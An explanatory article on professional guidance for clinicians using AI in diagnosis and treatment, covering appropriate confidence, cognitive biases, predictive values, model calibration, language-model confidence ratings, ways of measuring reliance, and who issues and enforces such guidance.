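# Guidance for clinicians on using AI in clinical decisions, and whether it helps them judge how far to trust an output

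## What it means to have the right confidence in an AI output

Health services, medical regulators and professional bodies give doctors, nurses and other clinicians guidance on using artificial intelligence (AI) to diagnose patients, predict what will happen to them and choose treatments. Most of this guidance leaves the decision, and responsibility for it, with the clinician, who therefore has to judge each output. Clinicians can harm a patient by believing a wrong output, or lose whatever benefit the software could have added by dismissing a right one. To avoid both mistakes, they need what the National Health Service (NHS) in the United Kingdom has since 2022 called appropriate confidence, which means believing a particular output as much as it deserves for a particular patient.

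### The tools and the people who use them

The AI outputs that clinicians use, which the NHS calls AI-derived information, range from a coloured box on a scan to a paragraph of advice. Image-reading tools analyse scans, photographs or slides. In breast screening, two people normally read each mammogram independently, and a screening service can use software for one of those readings. Risk scores turn a patient's records into a probability, and many set off an alert when it passes a threshold. A hospital might use one to warn ward staff that a patient is likely to deteriorate overnight. Language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, produce text in reply to a typed question, so a general practitioner (GP, or family doctor) can describe a patient's symptoms and get back a list of possible diagnoses. Note-taking tools record a consultation and draft the letter or the entry in the notes. They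 are relevant here only when the draft affects a decision, such as when a summary leaves out an allergy the patient mentioned and the next doctor relies on it to prescribe.

*Doctors using AI share thoughts on its growing use in medicine*, from the General Medical Council (the UK's medical regulator), describes research into doctors' use of these tools. Doctors who used generative AI (software that produces text or images from a prompt) had often started on their own initiative, while those who used diagnostic or decision-support systems got them through their workplace. Many were unsure which of the technologies they worked with counted as AI, which is a reason to read surveys of AI use with some care.

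The highest figures come from the United States. In *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, Thompson (2026) reported a West Health-Gallup survey in which 89% of 1,007 clinicians had used AI for work in the past year, though only 20% had any formal training on it. For its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), the American Medical Association asked doctors a narrower question, which of 17 named uses they had brought into their practice, and 72% picked at least one, up from 48% in 2024. The association's headline figure of 81% also counts the 9% who did not know what their practice offered. Much of this use has little to do with judging a patient. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, followed by several kinds of paperwork. Assistive diagnosis was at 17%, up from 12% in 2024.

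British doctors report using AI less. The Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?*, a 2025 report written with the Royal College of General Practitioners, found that 28% of 2,108 GPs used it. Of those users, 57% had AI help with notes and 28% used it to support clinical decisions, or about 8% of all the GPs who answered. Uppsala University's *One in Four UK GPs Now Using Generative AI in Clinical Practice* (2025) gives a similar overall share for generative AI alone. Among hospital doctors, the Royal College of Physicians found in June 2025 that 16% used AI tools every day, 15% every week, and 63% rarely or never. When asked what AI supported in their organisations, 42% named the interpretation of scans or pathology samples and 19% named clinical decisions. Fewer than 23 of 317 respondents named prediction of any kind, such as predicting deterioration. About 3% of the 18,808 members and fellows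 the college emailed replied, so its figures are a rough guide at best.

Usage records don't depend on what doctors remember or count as AI. A study in the medical journal *JAMA* used records from OpenEvidence, a language-model service that answers clinical questions. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, from October 2026, the service had 355 monthly active users in January 2024 and 703,265 in June 2026, all US clinicians. Clinical decisions were the subject of 51.9% of queries, mostly about treatment and management, with diagnosis accounting for 13.9%. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* notes that the company supplied the data and employs three of the study's authors. It also reports that about 70% of surgeons' queries concerned non-surgical topics, which matters for confidence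 because doctors are less able to catch a bad answer in a field they don't know well.

### Trust, trustworthiness and confidence

The NHS set out its position in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT was released. The NHS AI Lab, a programme for bringing AI into the health service, and Health Education England, then the body responsible for training NHS staff in England, published *Understanding Healthcare Workers' Confidence in AI* that month (HTN, *NHS AI Lab and HEE report on understanding healthcare workers’ confidence*, 2022). A second report, on education and training, followed. Health Education England's *Methodology* says the work drew on a review of academic literature and semi-structured interviews with hospital and primary care staff, companies, regulators and academics. The researchers ran no experiments. Their framework is conceptual, and its claims about how clinicians behave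 are only as strong as the studies it cites and the experience of the people interviewed.

In both the literature and the interviews, people tended to use "trust" and "confidence" interchangeably and to treat more trust in AI as good in itself. Health Education England's *Key concept*, the chapter on vocabulary, distinguishes trust, trustworthiness and confidence. Trust is a belief in a product or system, and it is typically binary, so a person either trusts the thing or does not. Trustworthiness is the quality of a product that deserves trust or confidence. Confidence is also a belief, but it comes in degrees and can change with the circumstances. The choice of word affects what a hospital counts as success. If it aims for the right level of confidence rather than for trust, it has to ask whether a clinician's doubt is justified before treating that doubt as an obstacle.

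Health Education England uses this vocabulary to build a two-stage framework. In the first stage, before a tool reaches any patient, governance and implementation should establish that it is trustworthy, and confidence in it should rise as a result. Governance means regulation and standards, evaluation, guidelines, and clarity about who is liable when something goes wrong. Implementation means fitting the tool into a hospital's computer systems and routines, including local validation, which tests the tool on the hospital's own patients, equipment and workflow. This stage applies to every AI system in healthcare, including those that schedule appointments.

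When an AI tool informs a clinical decision, the clinician has to judge how much confidence to place in a particular output and weigh that output against everything else known about the patient. According to Health Education England, the right level of confidence may be low even for a good tool, because the output may contradict strong clinical evidence or the clinician may be using the tool in an unusual clinical situation. Suppose a hospital has tested an image reader on thousands of chest X-rays and found it accurate. A radiologist can accept that finding and still doubt the output for a patient whose past surgery has left a chest unlike any in the test.

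Clinicians already make this kind of judgement about ordinary tests. Health Education England's *Aspects of clinical reasoning and decision making (CRDM)* gives the example of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood test for prostate cancer, and attributes to it a 75% false positive rate and a 15% false negative rate. It appears to mean that three in four raised results come from men without cancer and about one in seven normal results from men who have it. Doctors know this and counsel patients accordingly. The judgement is harder with AI. A laboratory test's error rate stays roughly constant across broad groups of patients, or varies with known factors such as age, but the features of a case that cause an AI system to err may be complex and often unknown. Performance can also drop sharply at the edge of what the system was built for, which engineers call brittleness. Clinicians also cannot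 rely on their own sense of which cases are difficult, because software may fail on cases that people find easy.

Health Education England advises clinicians to question a prediction that goes against their intuition or the other evidence. It also advises them to take such a prediction seriously, because the software may have found a pattern in the patient's data that a person would miss. Both pieces of advice are reasonable, but its framework has no rule for choosing between them when a doctor disagrees with an output.

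The framework also assumes that an institution vets a tool before clinicians use it. Doctors who use a chatbot through a personal account skip that stage. In the Royal College of Physicians survey, 69% of the 305 who answered the question said they used personal access to ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot for clinical questions. In the Nuffield Trust's survey, 15% of all GPs used at least some tools they had obtained themselves. Nobody has validated those tools on local patients, so these doctors have to judge how good the tool is in general as well as whether to trust a particular output.

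### A graph and its ancestry

Health Education England illustrates appropriate confidence with a graph. The vertical axis shows a clinician's confidence in an output, from 0 to 100%, and the horizontal axis shows the confidence the output deserves, on the same scale. The two are equal along a 45-degree line from the origin. Points above the line represent inappropriately high confidence, such as 80% confidence in an output that deserves 30%. Points below it represent inappropriately low confidence, such as 40% confidence in an output that deserves 90%.

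Clinicians have calibrated confidence when their confidence in each output matches the real chance that it is right. A doctor who has heard, correctly, that a tool is right about 70% of the time might be 70% confident in every output. She would then trust outputs too much when their chance of being right is below 70%, and too little when it is above. Her estimate of the tool's overall accuracy is correct, but it doesn't help her tell which outputs are more likely to be right.

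The idea predates clinical AI and comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines in settings such as aircraft cockpits and industrial control rooms. *Humans and Automation* (1997), by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, separated misuse, in which people rely on automation too heavily and monitor it badly, from disuse, in which they neglect automation that would have helped them, often because of false alarms. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See described calibration as the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. They too drew it as a diagonal, with overtrust above and distrust below. Their paper's subtitle is *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, and Benda and colleagues, whom Health Education England cites, argued for the same aim in medical AI in 2021. Reliance is what the clinician does with the output, whether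 following, modifying or rejecting it. This behaviour is what matters for the patient, and it may differ from how much the clinician claims to trust the tool.

### Five biases

Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning* lists five habits of mind that can give a clinician too much or too little confidence in an AI output, but does not present the list as complete.

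Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without examining it critically. For example, a junior doctor at the end of a night shift might see that the software has flagged nothing on a chest X-ray and send the patient home without studying the image. Clinicians are more likely to do this when they are short of time or lack confidence in the task. Interviewees thought automation bias could occur even with software that seems low-risk. Some tools only move urgent scans up the radiologist's queue. The radiologist still reads every scan, but may come to treat the absence of a flag as a sign that nothing is wrong.

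Aversion bias is scepticism about AI despite strong evidence that it performed well in evaluation. For example, a radiologist with twenty years' experience might ignore the marks of a well-tested mammography tool because she has always managed without one.

With alert fatigue, clinicians ignore a system's alerts because too many earlier ones were false, or seemed to be. For example, after thirty false alarms for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, a nurse might dismiss the alarm for a patient who has it. Not all of this doubt is bias, since low confidence in the next alert is appropriate if only one in thirty is right. Whoever set the alert threshold is then partly responsible for fixing the problem, which Health Education England often attributes to over-cautious settings. The nurse's mistake is not checking the patient because of that low confidence, when missing a case of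 sepsis does much more harm than an unnecessary check.

The last two biases depend on what the clinician already thinks. Confirmation bias means accepting an output uncritically because it agrees with one's own intuition. For example, a GP who has decided that a mole is harmless might take the software's "benign" result as proof, even though the photograph was blurred. Rejection bias means dismissing an output without due consideration because it contradicts one's intuition. An emergency doctor who is sure that a patient's chest pain is muscular might dismiss a high cardiac risk score without looking again at the heart tracing.

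A clinician can easily have both biases, becoming surer when the software agrees and dismissing it when it doesn't. The software then never changes a decision, and the clinician only becomes surer of a wrong first opinion. Health Education England's interviewees wanted training to teach clinicians to recognise these biases in themselves. They also suggested that clinicians record a first judgement before seeing the output, although according to the same chapter, showing the output late can make people more likely to reject it wrongly.

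## How to work out the confidence an output deserves, and how to measure whether clinicians have it

Placing a clinician on Health Education England's graph requires knowing how much confidence an output deserved and how much the clinician had in it. For a simple flag, doctors can estimate the deserved confidence with the arithmetic they already use for blood tests. The clinician's confidence is harder to assess, because the usual measures, such as trust ratings, can't show whether it was appropriate.

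### The chance that a flag is right

Developers usually report two figures for a tool that flags a disease. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it doesn't flag. The chance that a particular flag is right is a different figure, the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged patients who have the disease. It depends on sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, meaning how common the disease is among the patients tested. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who don't have the disease.

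Suppose a tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and a hospital uses it on 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have the disease (20% prevalence). The tool flags 180 of those 200. It also flags 80 of the 800 patients without the disease, so 180 of its 260 flags (about 69%) are right. A screening clinic uses the same tool on 1,000 people, only 10 of whom have the disease (1% prevalence). The tool flags 9 of the 10 and 99 of the other 990, so 9 of its 108 flags (about 8%) are right. A clinician told that the tool was "90% accurate" would be too confident in a flag at the hospital and far too confident in one at the clinic.

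Software that looks for bleeding in the brain also raises many false alarms when it is used on unselected emergency patients. In this group, 49.6% to 60.8% of its alerts are right, according to the meta-analysis *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, while fewer than 2% of the scans it leaves unflagged contain a bleed. A radiologist should still look at a flagged scan quickly, just as a nurse should check the patient after a doubtful sepsis alarm.

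A negative result deserves less confidence when the disease is common. In *Artificial intelligence in prostate MRI*, software had 91.3% sensitivity for significant prostate cancer in a group of men with a high rate of the disease. Its negative predictive value was only 0.40, so six in ten of the men it cleared had the cancer. Radiologists did little better, at 0.45. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies tell departments that predictive values at the actual disease prevalence matter more to radiologists than overall accuracy, sensitivity or specificity.

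### Adding other evidence about the patient

A clinician normally knows more about a patient than which clinic they came to. The likelihood ratio lets her start from her own estimate instead of the prevalence. For a flag, it is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate (100% minus the specificity). The illustrative tool has a ratio of 90/10, or 9, which means that a flag is nine times as common in patients with the disease as in patients without it. The calculation uses odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

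odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

A 20% chance is odds of 0.25. Multiplying by 9 gives odds of 2.25, which convert back to 2.25/3.25, or 69%, the same answer as before. For AI-assisted microscopy that detects a parasitic worm infection, *Accuracy of AI-assisted diagnostic tools for Schistosoma haematobium* gives a likelihood ratio of 7.6 for a positive result and 0.14 for a negative one. A patient with a 20% chance of infection before the test therefore has about a 66% chance after a positive result and about a 3% chance after a negative one.

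Evidence against the disease lowers the figure. If the doctor finds a sign on examination that is five times as common in people without the disease as in people with it, that sign has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 and reduces the odds of disease from 0.25 to 0.05. A flag from the tool then raises the odds to 0.45, a chance of about 31%, so this flag is more likely to be wrong than right even though the tool is as accurate as before.

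Other facts about a patient make the flag less informative. Health Education England describes a man with a high AI risk score for prostate cancer who takes an unusual medication that may change how his prostate looks on a scan. If the drug tripled the illustrative tool's false positive rate to 30%, the likelihood ratio would drop from 9 to 3, and a flag would raise a 20% chance only to 43%. In practice, probably no one has measured the tool's performance in men who take that drug. Health Education England advises the clinician to rely instead on her own assessment of the images and the patient.

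The multiplication also goes wrong when the clinician and the software use the same evidence. Suppose a radiologist is exactly as accurate as the tool, so her own reading of a chest X-ray also has a likelihood ratio of 9. She sees a suspicious shadow, which raises the patient's chance of disease from 20% to 69%. If the tool then flags the image and its errors are independent of hers, the chance rises to 95%. But if the tool responds to the same shadows and errs on exactly the same images, its flag adds no information and the chance stays at 69%. Real cases mostly fall between these extremes, and a clinician can rarely tell where.

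Researchers call this double-counting correlation neglect. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found it in professional radiologists, who treated AI predictions as independent of their own information while also giving the predictions too little weight. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, worked out its consequences mathematically. They define the value of information, v, as the most it could reduce the expected harm from wrong decisions. The most that an AI output A can add to what a human already knows, H, is then

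v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H)

Someone who counts shared evidence twice gets less of this benefit. In their model, when the overlap is moderate and the AI is weak, the person would decide better without the AI. This result depends on the model's assumptions, and they derived it without observing any clinicians.

Interviewees told Health Education England that clinicians might treat an output like the opinion of an outside specialist, such as a radiologist who has seen the scan but knows only part of the patient's history. This works only if the clinician knows what the software took into account. Health Education England gives the example of a primary care doctor who uses AI to test a mole on a patient with strong risk factors for skin cancer and gets the result "benign". The doctor has a good reason to refer the patient anyway if the software ignored those risk factors, but if it included them,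 referring the patient because of them would count them twice.

### When the software gives a probability

Many risk scores and some image readers produce a probability instead of a flag. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that about 70% of patients given a 70% probability turn out to have the disease. A calibrated probability is more useful than a predictive value because it separates clear cases from borderline ones, while every flag from the illustrative tool looks the same. It already reflects how common the disease was among the patients used to develop the model, so a clinician shouldn't combine it with the prevalence again and should adjust it only for evidence the model lacked.

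A model can be badly calibrated and still good at discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to patients who have the disease than to those who don't. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of two cardiovascular risk models on two million UK patients. The models discriminated almost equally well, with QRISK2 scoring 0.771 and NICE Framingham 0.776 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But QRISK2 was well calibrated, while NICE Framingham overestimated risk. If doctors treated everyone with a predicted ten-year risk above 20%, they would treat 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 using QRISK2 and 206 using NICE Framingham. Yet studies of machine-learning prediction models leave out calibration more often than any other performance measure, according to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in heart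 surgery.

Calibration can fail when a hospital uses a model on patients unlike those it was built for. If the illustrative tool printed "69%" beside every flag, it would be calibrated at the hospital with 20% prevalence, but the figure would be too high at the screening clinic, where 8% of flags are right. Changes in referrals, treatments or measuring equipment can have similar effects, even within one hospital. Overfitting, in which a model picks up chance patterns in the data used to build it, also harms calibration. It makes the model's probabilities too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones.

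Prevalence alone doesn't always predict whether a model's probabilities will be too high or too low. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a model for obstructed coronary arteries, built on 5,677 patients in Europe and America, 31% of whom had the disease. When researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, Austria, its probabilities were too high overall and too extreme, although the higher prevalence there, 44%, might have suggested they would be too low. Researchers improved the probabilities by refitting the model to the Innsbruck patients. A hospital therefore has to test a model on its own patients, which can take a lot of data. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the disease and 200 without for a precise calibration curve. At 1% prevalence, a hospital would need about 20,000 patients to find 200 with the disease.

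Even a well-calibrated probability is an average over a group of patients. Among patients to whom a model assigns a 70% probability of disease, 70% might have the disease overall, but 85% of the younger ones and 55% of the older ones. Van Calster and colleagues consider it utopian to expect a model to be right for every combination of patient characteristics. The deserved confidence on Health Education England's graph is therefore always an estimate for patients similar to the one being assessed, and clinicians can reasonably disagree about which patients are similar.

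### Why language models rarely come with a usable number

A doctor who asks a language model for a diagnosis usually gets a fluent answer without a probability. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* explains that an ordinary image classifier calculates a probability for each possible label, whereas a language model uses probabilities to generate text piece by piece. These probabilities apply to the wording, and the text can sound certain even when the model assigned similar probabilities to several different answers.

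A doctor who asks a model how sure it is may not get a reliable answer. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, gave six models 2,000 multiple-choice questions from 20 medical specialties and had each model rate its confidence in every answer from 0 to 100. They measured the average gap between these ratings and the share of answers that were correct. This gap ranged from 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 12.7 for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model, with 90.4% correct, but ranked fifth for calibration because it was overconfident. The gap also varied by specialty, from 4.1 points for questions about skin to 14.1 for social and preventive medicine, so a doctor who has learned to rely on a model's ratings in one field could be misled by them in another.

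These were exam questions, and the ratings were far less useful in some other tests. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, the correlation between a model's stated certainty and its accuracy was never above 0.124, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In one part of a breast cancer pathology test described in *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research*, models gave an average confidence of 67.6 out of 100 but got about half their answers right. They were no more confident when right than when wrong, so a doctor couldn't have used the ratings to decide which answers to check.

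*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found that the probability a model assigned to its chosen answer was better calibrated than the confidence it stated in words, though the difference was small for GPT-4o. Doctors using a chatbot don't normally see these probabilities, and an open-ended answer has no single option for them to apply to.

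### Why trust, agreement and accuracy are poor measures

Researchers could check a clinician's calibration the same way as a model's, by asking her how likely each output is to be right and comparing her answers with the results, but they more often measure something easier. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI appropriately. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and others asked about trust.

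How much people say they trust an AI is only loosely related to how often they follow it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' answers to a trust questionnaire with how often they followed the AI's recommendations. The correlation was 0.425, so stated trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Even a perfect correlation would have shown only that people who trusted the AI more also followed it more often, not whether they were right to do so.

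Agreement rates have a different problem, which is that they include cases where the person would have given the same answer without the AI. To avoid it, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, had people decide, see the advice and then decide again. They counted only cases where the advice differed from the first decision, and calculated two shares:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of correct advice that people adopted when their first decision was wrong.
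- Relative self-reliance is the share of correct first decisions that people kept when the advice was wrong.

They call the pair appropriateness of reliance. Someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance.

To illustrate the measure, suppose a doctor makes a yes-or-no decision in 100 cases. Before she sees the AI's output, she and the AI are both right in 60 cases, only she is right in 10, only the AI is right in 20, and both are wrong in 10. After seeing the output, she switches to the AI's answer in 15 of the 20 cases where only the AI was right. The last two columns show the results if she keeps her own answer in 6 or 3, respectively, of the 10 cases where only she was right.

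| First answers | Cases | Doctor alone | AI alone | Adopts 15, keeps 6 | Adopts 15, keeps 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the doctor right | 10 | 10 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Only the AI right | 20 | 0 | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total correct** | **100** | **70** | **80** | **81** | **78** |

If she keeps 6, her relative AI reliance is 75%, her relative self-reliance is 60%, and she gets 81 cases right. That is more than her own 70 or the AI's 80, but choosing correctly in every disagreement would have given her 90. If she keeps only 3, her relative self-reliance is 30% and she gets 78 right, which is worse than the AI alone. Both totals assume that her results on the other 70 cases stay the same. In practice, a doctor might reconsider and solve a case that she and the AI both got wrong, or change a right answer to a wrong one.

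The example also shows why agreement and final accuracy are misleading measures. Her final answer matches the AI's in 89 cases when she gets 81 right, and in 92 cases when she gets 78 right, so her agreement goes up as her decisions get worse. Final accuracy can be the same for doctors who make opposite mistakes. A doctor who accepts nearly everything, adopting all 20 correct suggestions but keeping only 1 of her 10 correct judgements, would also get 81 right. So would a doctor who is too sceptical, keeping all 10 correct judgements but adopting only 11 of the 20 correct suggestions.

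### Telling good advice from bad

In a yes-or-no task, if a person switches to the AI's answer equally often whether it is right or wrong, the share of her correct judgements that she keeps and the share of her wrong judgements that she corrects add up to 100%. Only a total above 100% suggests that she can tell good advice from bad. The doctor who keeps 6 of her 10 correct judgements has a total of 135%, and the doctor who keeps 3 has 105%.

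By this standard, participants in the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues could barely tell correct advice from wrong advice. They judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with AI advice that was wrong half the time. Those who saw the advice without explanations adopted 29.6% of the correct advice and kept 71.9% of their own correct judgements, a total of 101.5%. So they switched to the AI's answer about 30% of the time when it was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong. A general reluctance to switch explains the 71.9% just as well as an ability to recognise wrong advice, which is how Schemmer and colleagues interpreted it.

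A change to a tool can increase the share of correct advice people adopt while reducing the share of their own correct judgements they keep. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people adopted more correct advice when explanations included examples than when they were based on features alone. But people who saw examples kept fewer of their own correct judgements than people who saw no explanation. A combined score can hide this trade-off. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect of explanations on whether people followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so the higher score is not evidence that people got better at telling right advice from wrong.

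A more basic objection to judging reliance by results is that it counts some sensible decisions as over-reliance. If advice has a 95% chance of being right, a doctor is sensible to follow it, even if it turns out to be wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that measures based on outcomes can also lead to contradictions. The doctor who got 78 cases right, for example, would have done better by always following the AI, which suggests she relied on it too little. Yet she gave up 7 correct judgements and rejected only 5 correct suggestions, which suggests she relied on it too much.

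Guo and colleagues deal with this by separating how often a person follows the AI from how well she chooses when to follow it. The doctor followed it in 22 of the 30 disagreements. If she had chosen the best 22, she would have got 88 cases right. She fell 12 short of 90, 2 because she followed the AI too often and 10 because she followed it in the wrong cases. This calculation is fair only if she had enough information to tell the AI's 20 correct answers from its 10 wrong ones. If nothing distinguished them, her best policy was to follow the AI every time, and she relied on it too little. The two errors need different remedies. Telling a doctor how accurate a tool is can correct how often she follows it, but to choose the right cases she needs information about each case and a reason to examine it.

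These measures are hard to use in a hospital. Staff would have to record a first judgement before seeing the output and later find out the right answer, which might take a biopsy or months of follow-up. In a simple percentage, a missed cancer also counts the same as an unnecessary biopsy. Collecting enough errors takes longer when the tool is more accurate, since a tool that is right 95% of the time gives a doctor at most 5 chances in 100 cases to resist a wrong output. Experimenters can include more errors than a real tool would make, as Schemmer and colleagues did, but participants may then behave differently from doctors who rarely see the tool fail. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers rather than doctors.

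## Who writes the guidance, and how

A doctor who uses AI to read a scan may have guidance from five or six organisations, including her hospital, her specialty college and the regulator that registers her. Some of these organisations decide what manufacturers can sell and others direct hospitals, but few can penalise a doctor for acting on an AI output she should have doubted.

### Who can hold a clinician to it

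| Who issues it | Examples | Whom it can bind | Power over an individual clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators | European Union, through its AI Act | Companies and anyone who uses AI professionally | Some, if she works for herself |
| Product regulators | Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) in the UK, Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the US | Manufacturers | None over her clinical judgement |
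| Health-system bodies | NHS England, National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), Australia's health department | Hospitals and other services, to varying degrees | Indirect, through her employer |
| Professional regulators | General Medical Council, Medical Council of New Zealand, US state medical boards | Registered clinicians | Can lead to limits on her practice or loss of her registration |
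| Specialty colleges | Royal College of Radiologists | No one outside their membership | None over her registration |
| International bodies | World Health Organization (WHO), World Medical Association | No one directly | None |
| Voluntary US bodies | Joint Commission with the Coalition for Health AI, Federation of State Medical Boards | Organisations that choose to adopt it | None directly |

Professional regulators have the most direct power over clinicians. The General Medical Council keeps the UK's register of doctors, and a tribunal can suspend doctors or remove them from the register for falling seriously short of the council's standards. US state medical boards have similar powers. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents them, adopted recommendations on AI in 2024 but can't discipline anyone itself.

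Employers can also discipline staff, so clinicians have more reason to follow advice written for hospitals once their own hospital makes it local policy. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, issued voluntary guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. The Commission could put far more pressure on hospitals by making parts of that guidance a condition of accreditation.

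The MHRA and the FDA can keep an unsafe product off the market, but they don't supervise how a doctor weighs its output. The FDA also doesn't regulate some decision-support software as a device. In the UK, independent organisations called approved bodies assess many devices before sale, but this may change. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that a bill before Parliament would allow a licensing system in which the MHRA might assess devices itself.

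When a doctor uses a personal account to ask a chatbot about a patient, she usually bypasses both the product regulator and her employer, but her professional regulator's guidance still applies. Under the Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care* (2026), a doctor using an AI system that her employer, institution or professional body hasn't approved or endorsed must take "reasonable steps" to assure herself that it is safe and suitable.

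Colleges and international bodies rely on persuasion. The Royal College of Radiologists, for example, describes itself in *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* as a professional membership body, and it cannot remove a radiologist from the medical register. Its advice can still affect a radiologist's career, because a tribunal may treat a respected college's guidance as evidence of what a competent radiologist would have done.

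### How a professional regulator writes guidance

The WHO published six ethical principles for AI in health in 2021, after two years of consultation by a panel of international experts it had appointed. National medical associations vote on the World Medical Association's texts. Professional regulators tend to begin with duties doctors already have, such as working within their competence and keeping good records, and explain how these apply to AI. Australia's regulator, Ahpra, did this with its existing codes of conduct.

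The Medical Council of New Zealand did the same, and its published drafts show how the text developed. It consulted on the draft from 23 September to 29 October 2025. Specialty colleges commented, including the Royal New Zealand College of General Practitioners in *MCNZ* (2025) and the psychiatrists' college, RANZCP, in *Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Patient Care* (2025). The Council approved the final version on 17 February 2026 and published it on 10 March.

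The draft and final versions of the Medical Council of New Zealand's guidance both have 14 points, but the Council changed several that affect how a doctor judges an output. The draft, *Using artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care*, allowed doctors to use AI only for work they were competent to do without it, so a doctor who followed it would always have had her own judgement to compare with the output. The final version requires a doctor to be "skilled, trained and competent" and able to interpret the output accurately for the patient. This arguably allows a GP to use software that reads a type of image she can't read herself, as long as she understands what the result means.

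The Council also relaxed the duty to check information from AI tools. In the draft, doctors "must" check that the information suits the patient before acting on it. In the final version, they "should" check its accuracy and suitability "as far as is reasonably practicable". This is more realistic for a doctor who receives dozens of outputs a day, but it leaves her to decide which ones to check more closely.

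The draft would have made doctors record whether they accepted or rejected each AI recommendation, and why. Under the final version, doctors should note when AI influences a decision, and give reasons if they use AI outside usual practice or if not following a recommendation has significant implications for the patient. Following an output in routine use therefore takes less explanation than rejecting one in an important case. A busy doctor could find it easier to go along with a doubtful output, although the Council may just have wanted a record of the decisions most likely to cause a dispute.

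The Council also removed advice that would have helped doctors judge how far to trust a tool. The draft told them to check that any published benchmarking they relied on was independent of the tool's developer. The final version says only that a tool's data sources need to be accurate, reliable and relevant to the doctor's patients, which few doctors could check for themselves. The Council also dropped a call for doctors to "frequently upskill" and instead encouraged colleges, professional associations and employers to support their education.

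These changes mostly make the guidance easier to follow, as might be expected from the questions in the Medical Council of New Zealand's *Consultation* (2025). The Council asked whether each main section was clear and practical, what the guidance should cover, and whether every use of AI in patient care should require explicit consent. (The final version requires consent only in specific situations, such as when AI plays a significant role in diagnosis.) None of the consultation's seven questions was about how doctors respond to right and wrong outputs, or which instructions would help them tell the two apart.

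The Council cites no research on this in either version. The final text has no references, and the draft's five footnotes contain only a definition and references to a 2023 report on AI in healthcare from the office of New Zealand's chief science adviser, the Council's own statement on consent, a privacy code and work on Māori control of data. The Council's staff may have read studies of automation bias without citing them, but a doctor reading the guidance can't tell whether the instruction to check outputs is based on evidence that checking works or on the older principle that doctors answer for their decisions.

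It is also unclear how much force the final version lost when the Medical Council of New Zealand changed its label from a "statement" containing "standards" to "guidance". The Council still lists it in its *Current standards*, a collection that the Council, the country's disciplinary tribunal and its Health and Disability Commissioner use as benchmarks for doctors' conduct, so a doctor would be unwise to treat it as optional.

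### General and specific guidance

The New Zealand guidance covers software ranging from note-taking to treatment recommendations, so it can't give the error rate of a particular tool. Health Education England's interviewees thought general guidelines might be enough for products with minor clinical consequences, but expected that each product with more serious consequences would need its own.

According to Health Education England, clinicians might not feel confident using AI in clinical decisions until established guidelines included it. They wanted these guidelines to come from NICE, which evaluates treatments and technologies for the NHS, or from the medical royal colleges, and would see endorsement by one of these bodies as a strong reason to adopt a product. An endorsement doesn't help clinicians recognise when a tool is wrong unless the guideline also describes where the tool tends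 to fail.

By 2022, NICE had published guidance on single AI products, including Zio XT, which detects abnormal heart rhythms. But the interviewees doubted that NICE could keep up with how many products were entering the market and how quickly companies changed them. Companies didn't have to submit their products to either of the two NICE programmes that evaluated diagnostic technologies. Some feared that a product would be out of date by the time they had gathered the clinical evidence and won approval, and smaller companies might not afford the studies. NICE could produce a shorter briefing in about four months, but this summarised the evidence and expert opinion without giving full guidance.

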